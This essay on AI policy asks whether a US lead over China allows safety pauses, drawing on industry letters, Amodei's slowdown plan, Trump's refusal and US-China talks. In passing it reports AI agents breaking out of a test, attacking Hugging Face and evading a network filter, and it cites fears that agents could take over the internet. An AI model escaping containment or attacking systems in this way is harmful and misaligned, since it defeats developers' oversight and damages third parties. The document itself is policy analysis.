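A two-week pause uses up about 7% of a seven-month lead, so China was not much of an obstacle to pauses this short. It is less clear that the lead made them possible. OpenAI paused even though Anthropic, its closest rival, could have gained from the delay. OpenAI's managers were reacting to a public failure that had involved another company, and most firms would find it difficult to carry on as normal after that, whether or not they were ahead.

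Aschenbrenner was concerned with the harder decision of whether to postpone a training run when the measurements are ambiguous and nothing has gone wrong yet. The closest case is OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company acted on its own tests. But OpenAI held back a product, and a company can keep improving a model it does not sell.

The August pauses also show how little a few weeks can achieve. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the agent slipped past the network filter on 20 September. OpenAI had time to strengthen some controls but not to work out how to keep its agents from breaking out. A large lead would at least give researchers months to work on such problems, which is the best argument for having one.

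### The letter and the essay

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow it down deliberately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed, as did Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both companies welcomed the idea, and that Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

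The signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown, and they disagreed about how useful it would be. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one.

They did agree that every company and every country was under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Since they worked at the leading companies in the leading country, this is good evidence that the existing lead had not made them feel free to stop. They may have been thinking more of each other than of China, and a company that wants to slow down has an interest in rules that also bind its competitors. Neither possibility supports the view that a national lead is enough to buy time for safety.

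On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the industry had to slow the improvement of its models because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not plan, deceive or hack well enough for researchers to learn much from them. By 2026 they could, so extra time would be useful. He wanted "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability. His plan had three steps:

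1. Every leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. For China he set out four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

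Amodei wanted more time than the lead he hoped to keep would provide. If the United States is about seven months ahead, it would lose its lead by slowing down for a year on its own, unless its slowdown also slowed China. He wrote that a coordinated strategy could give developers the time they need without giving up the American lead. He later told CBS that the hardest dilemma would be if China and other adversaries decided not to slow down. He therefore wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and distillation.

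### Whether China would overtake a slower America

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would keep going at the same speed. Leavy (2026) made this objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and thought Trump's instinct to refuse was correct.

ChinaTalk's essay makes the best case against it. Chinese companies progress partly by following closely behind American ones. They copy the answers of American models, buy training material more cheaply after a few months, and adopt methods that others have shown to work. The essay's writer thinks China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies tested each new model for six more months before releasing it, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

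A limit on computing power would shorten the US lead more, but by less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, an American company that gave up half its computing power would lose about three months of that lead. The writer concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement with China.

Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead will grow, but delaying a release will hold Chinese companies back less, because they will already be learning less from American models. Distillers may well find ways round the defences. They can still see the code that a model writes and the steps it takes on a user's computer, and Chinese companies have concentrated on copying this kind of programming work.

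ChinaTalk's argument is also about Chinese companies that follow American ones. It applies less to a Chinese government that responds to an American slowdown by gathering the country's scattered chips into one project. That would require a change in Chinese policy. Nothing in the public record suggests one was coming, but a slowdown of a year or two would give Beijing time to make it.

The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* used a game-theory model of a race between two countries, one of them ahead. In one version of the game, the leader pauses and the country behind uses the pause to sprint. The columnist thought Amodei was describing this situation but proposing the wrong remedy. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If so, telling Beijing about accidents such as the attack on Hugging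 Face might do more to stop the sprint than another export rule. The model cannot show that Chinese leaders would react this way, but sharing accident reports is easy enough to try.

Verification is the other difficulty. Amodei's model for a limit on self-improving AI was SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The columnist replied that satellites can count missiles but cannot see what a data centre is working on. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hard to detect from a distance. An early AI agreement might similarly cover only what each side can observe.

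Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubted that Beijing would accept any agreement that kept it permanently in second place. He thought the United States would have to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that bound both countries. Aschenbrenner and Amodei, by contrast, thought a country that is clearly behind would settle for a share of the benefits. On Salib's view, a larger American lead makes it easier for Washington to pause but gives Beijing less reason to sign a treaty.

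### Washington's answer

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal the day after it appeared. He said the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", as Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reported. Asked about a possible Chinese lead, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter".

This is a problem for supporters of a healthy lead. Trump mentioned the US lead as something to protect, not as something that would let him slow down. If officials think the winner gets everything, they have no reason to give up any of their lead, however long it is. But Trump also called fear of AI a "hoax", and someone who doubts the danger will not slow down whether or not his country is ahead. His refusal is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of a lead than it would be if he had accepted that the danger was real.

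On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditors are a weaker version of Amodei's first step, but the accord does not limit the rate of progress and no court can enforce it, so companies did not get the common rule that some wanted in order to slow down together.

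The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, attacked the same proposal from the other direction, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to contain China, according to Exame. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributed the criticism to China's commerce ministry, which would give it more weight. In both accounts, the complaint was about chips and American dominance. Amodei had asked China to cooperate while also proposing measures to hold it back, so Chinese officials could cite those measures as a reason to refuse.

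### Talks between the rivals

The two governments have discussed AI despite their rivalry. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that they had held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The next day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

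The incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Before the next meeting, the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that the real questions were what counted as an incident and who would answer the call, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

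Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve such talks. Supporters of a lead can cite this as evidence for their argument that a country negotiates better when it is ahead. But Chan also thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future, so the lead may have helped start talks without bringing a larger agreement any closer.

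Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad took effect the same day, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and Beijing had threatened to retaliate. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.

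Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview he said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Xinhua's account was broader and vaguer, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

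An agreement on military decisions would prevent some accidents in which soldiers hand too much over to a machine. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not making military decisions, and their developers had never meant them to leave the test. Bessent had said before the summit that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would address the failures of 2026 more directly. Neither measure would slow AI development. The events of September to November show that the two governments can compete over chips and cooperate on safety in the same week, but so far they have cooperated only in ways that slow neither of them down.

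### What each side can claim

Supporters of an American lead can argue that their theory hasn't been tested. Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead, and the United States had about seven months. He also expected a government to be in charge by the time the hardest choices came, but in 2026 competing companies were still making them. The pauses of 2026 happened in the United States while it was ahead, and they might have been shorter, or not happened at all, if a Chinese company had been only two weeks behind.

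Their critics can answer that four years of chip controls had not produced a two-year lead, and that the Institute for Progress' estimate implies that even a complete end to copying would produce only about half that. A plan that is safe only with a lead nobody has achieved is not much help to a country deciding what to do now. Critics can also note that in 2026 Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its lead, and that the president treated the national lead as a reason to continue.

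That evidence does not show that a longer lead would also go unused. Trump might have refused to slow down if China had been level with the US, and he would have had a better excuse. Nor does it show that restraint would have been safe, because no country tried it for longer than a few weeks.

The most important part of the theory remains untested, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, with a two-year lead or any other. Amodei thought that AI had begun to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026, but the pauses still took place while research was moving at close to its ordinary pace. If AI could do ten years of research in one, a two-week pause would give up nearly five months of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years. A government would then find it much harder to stop, even though continuing would be more dangerous.

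A better test may come sooner, in 2027, when the US lead should widen if the November chip rule and the new defences against distillation work. American companies and officials would then have more time, and observers could see whether they slow down more than they did in 2026.
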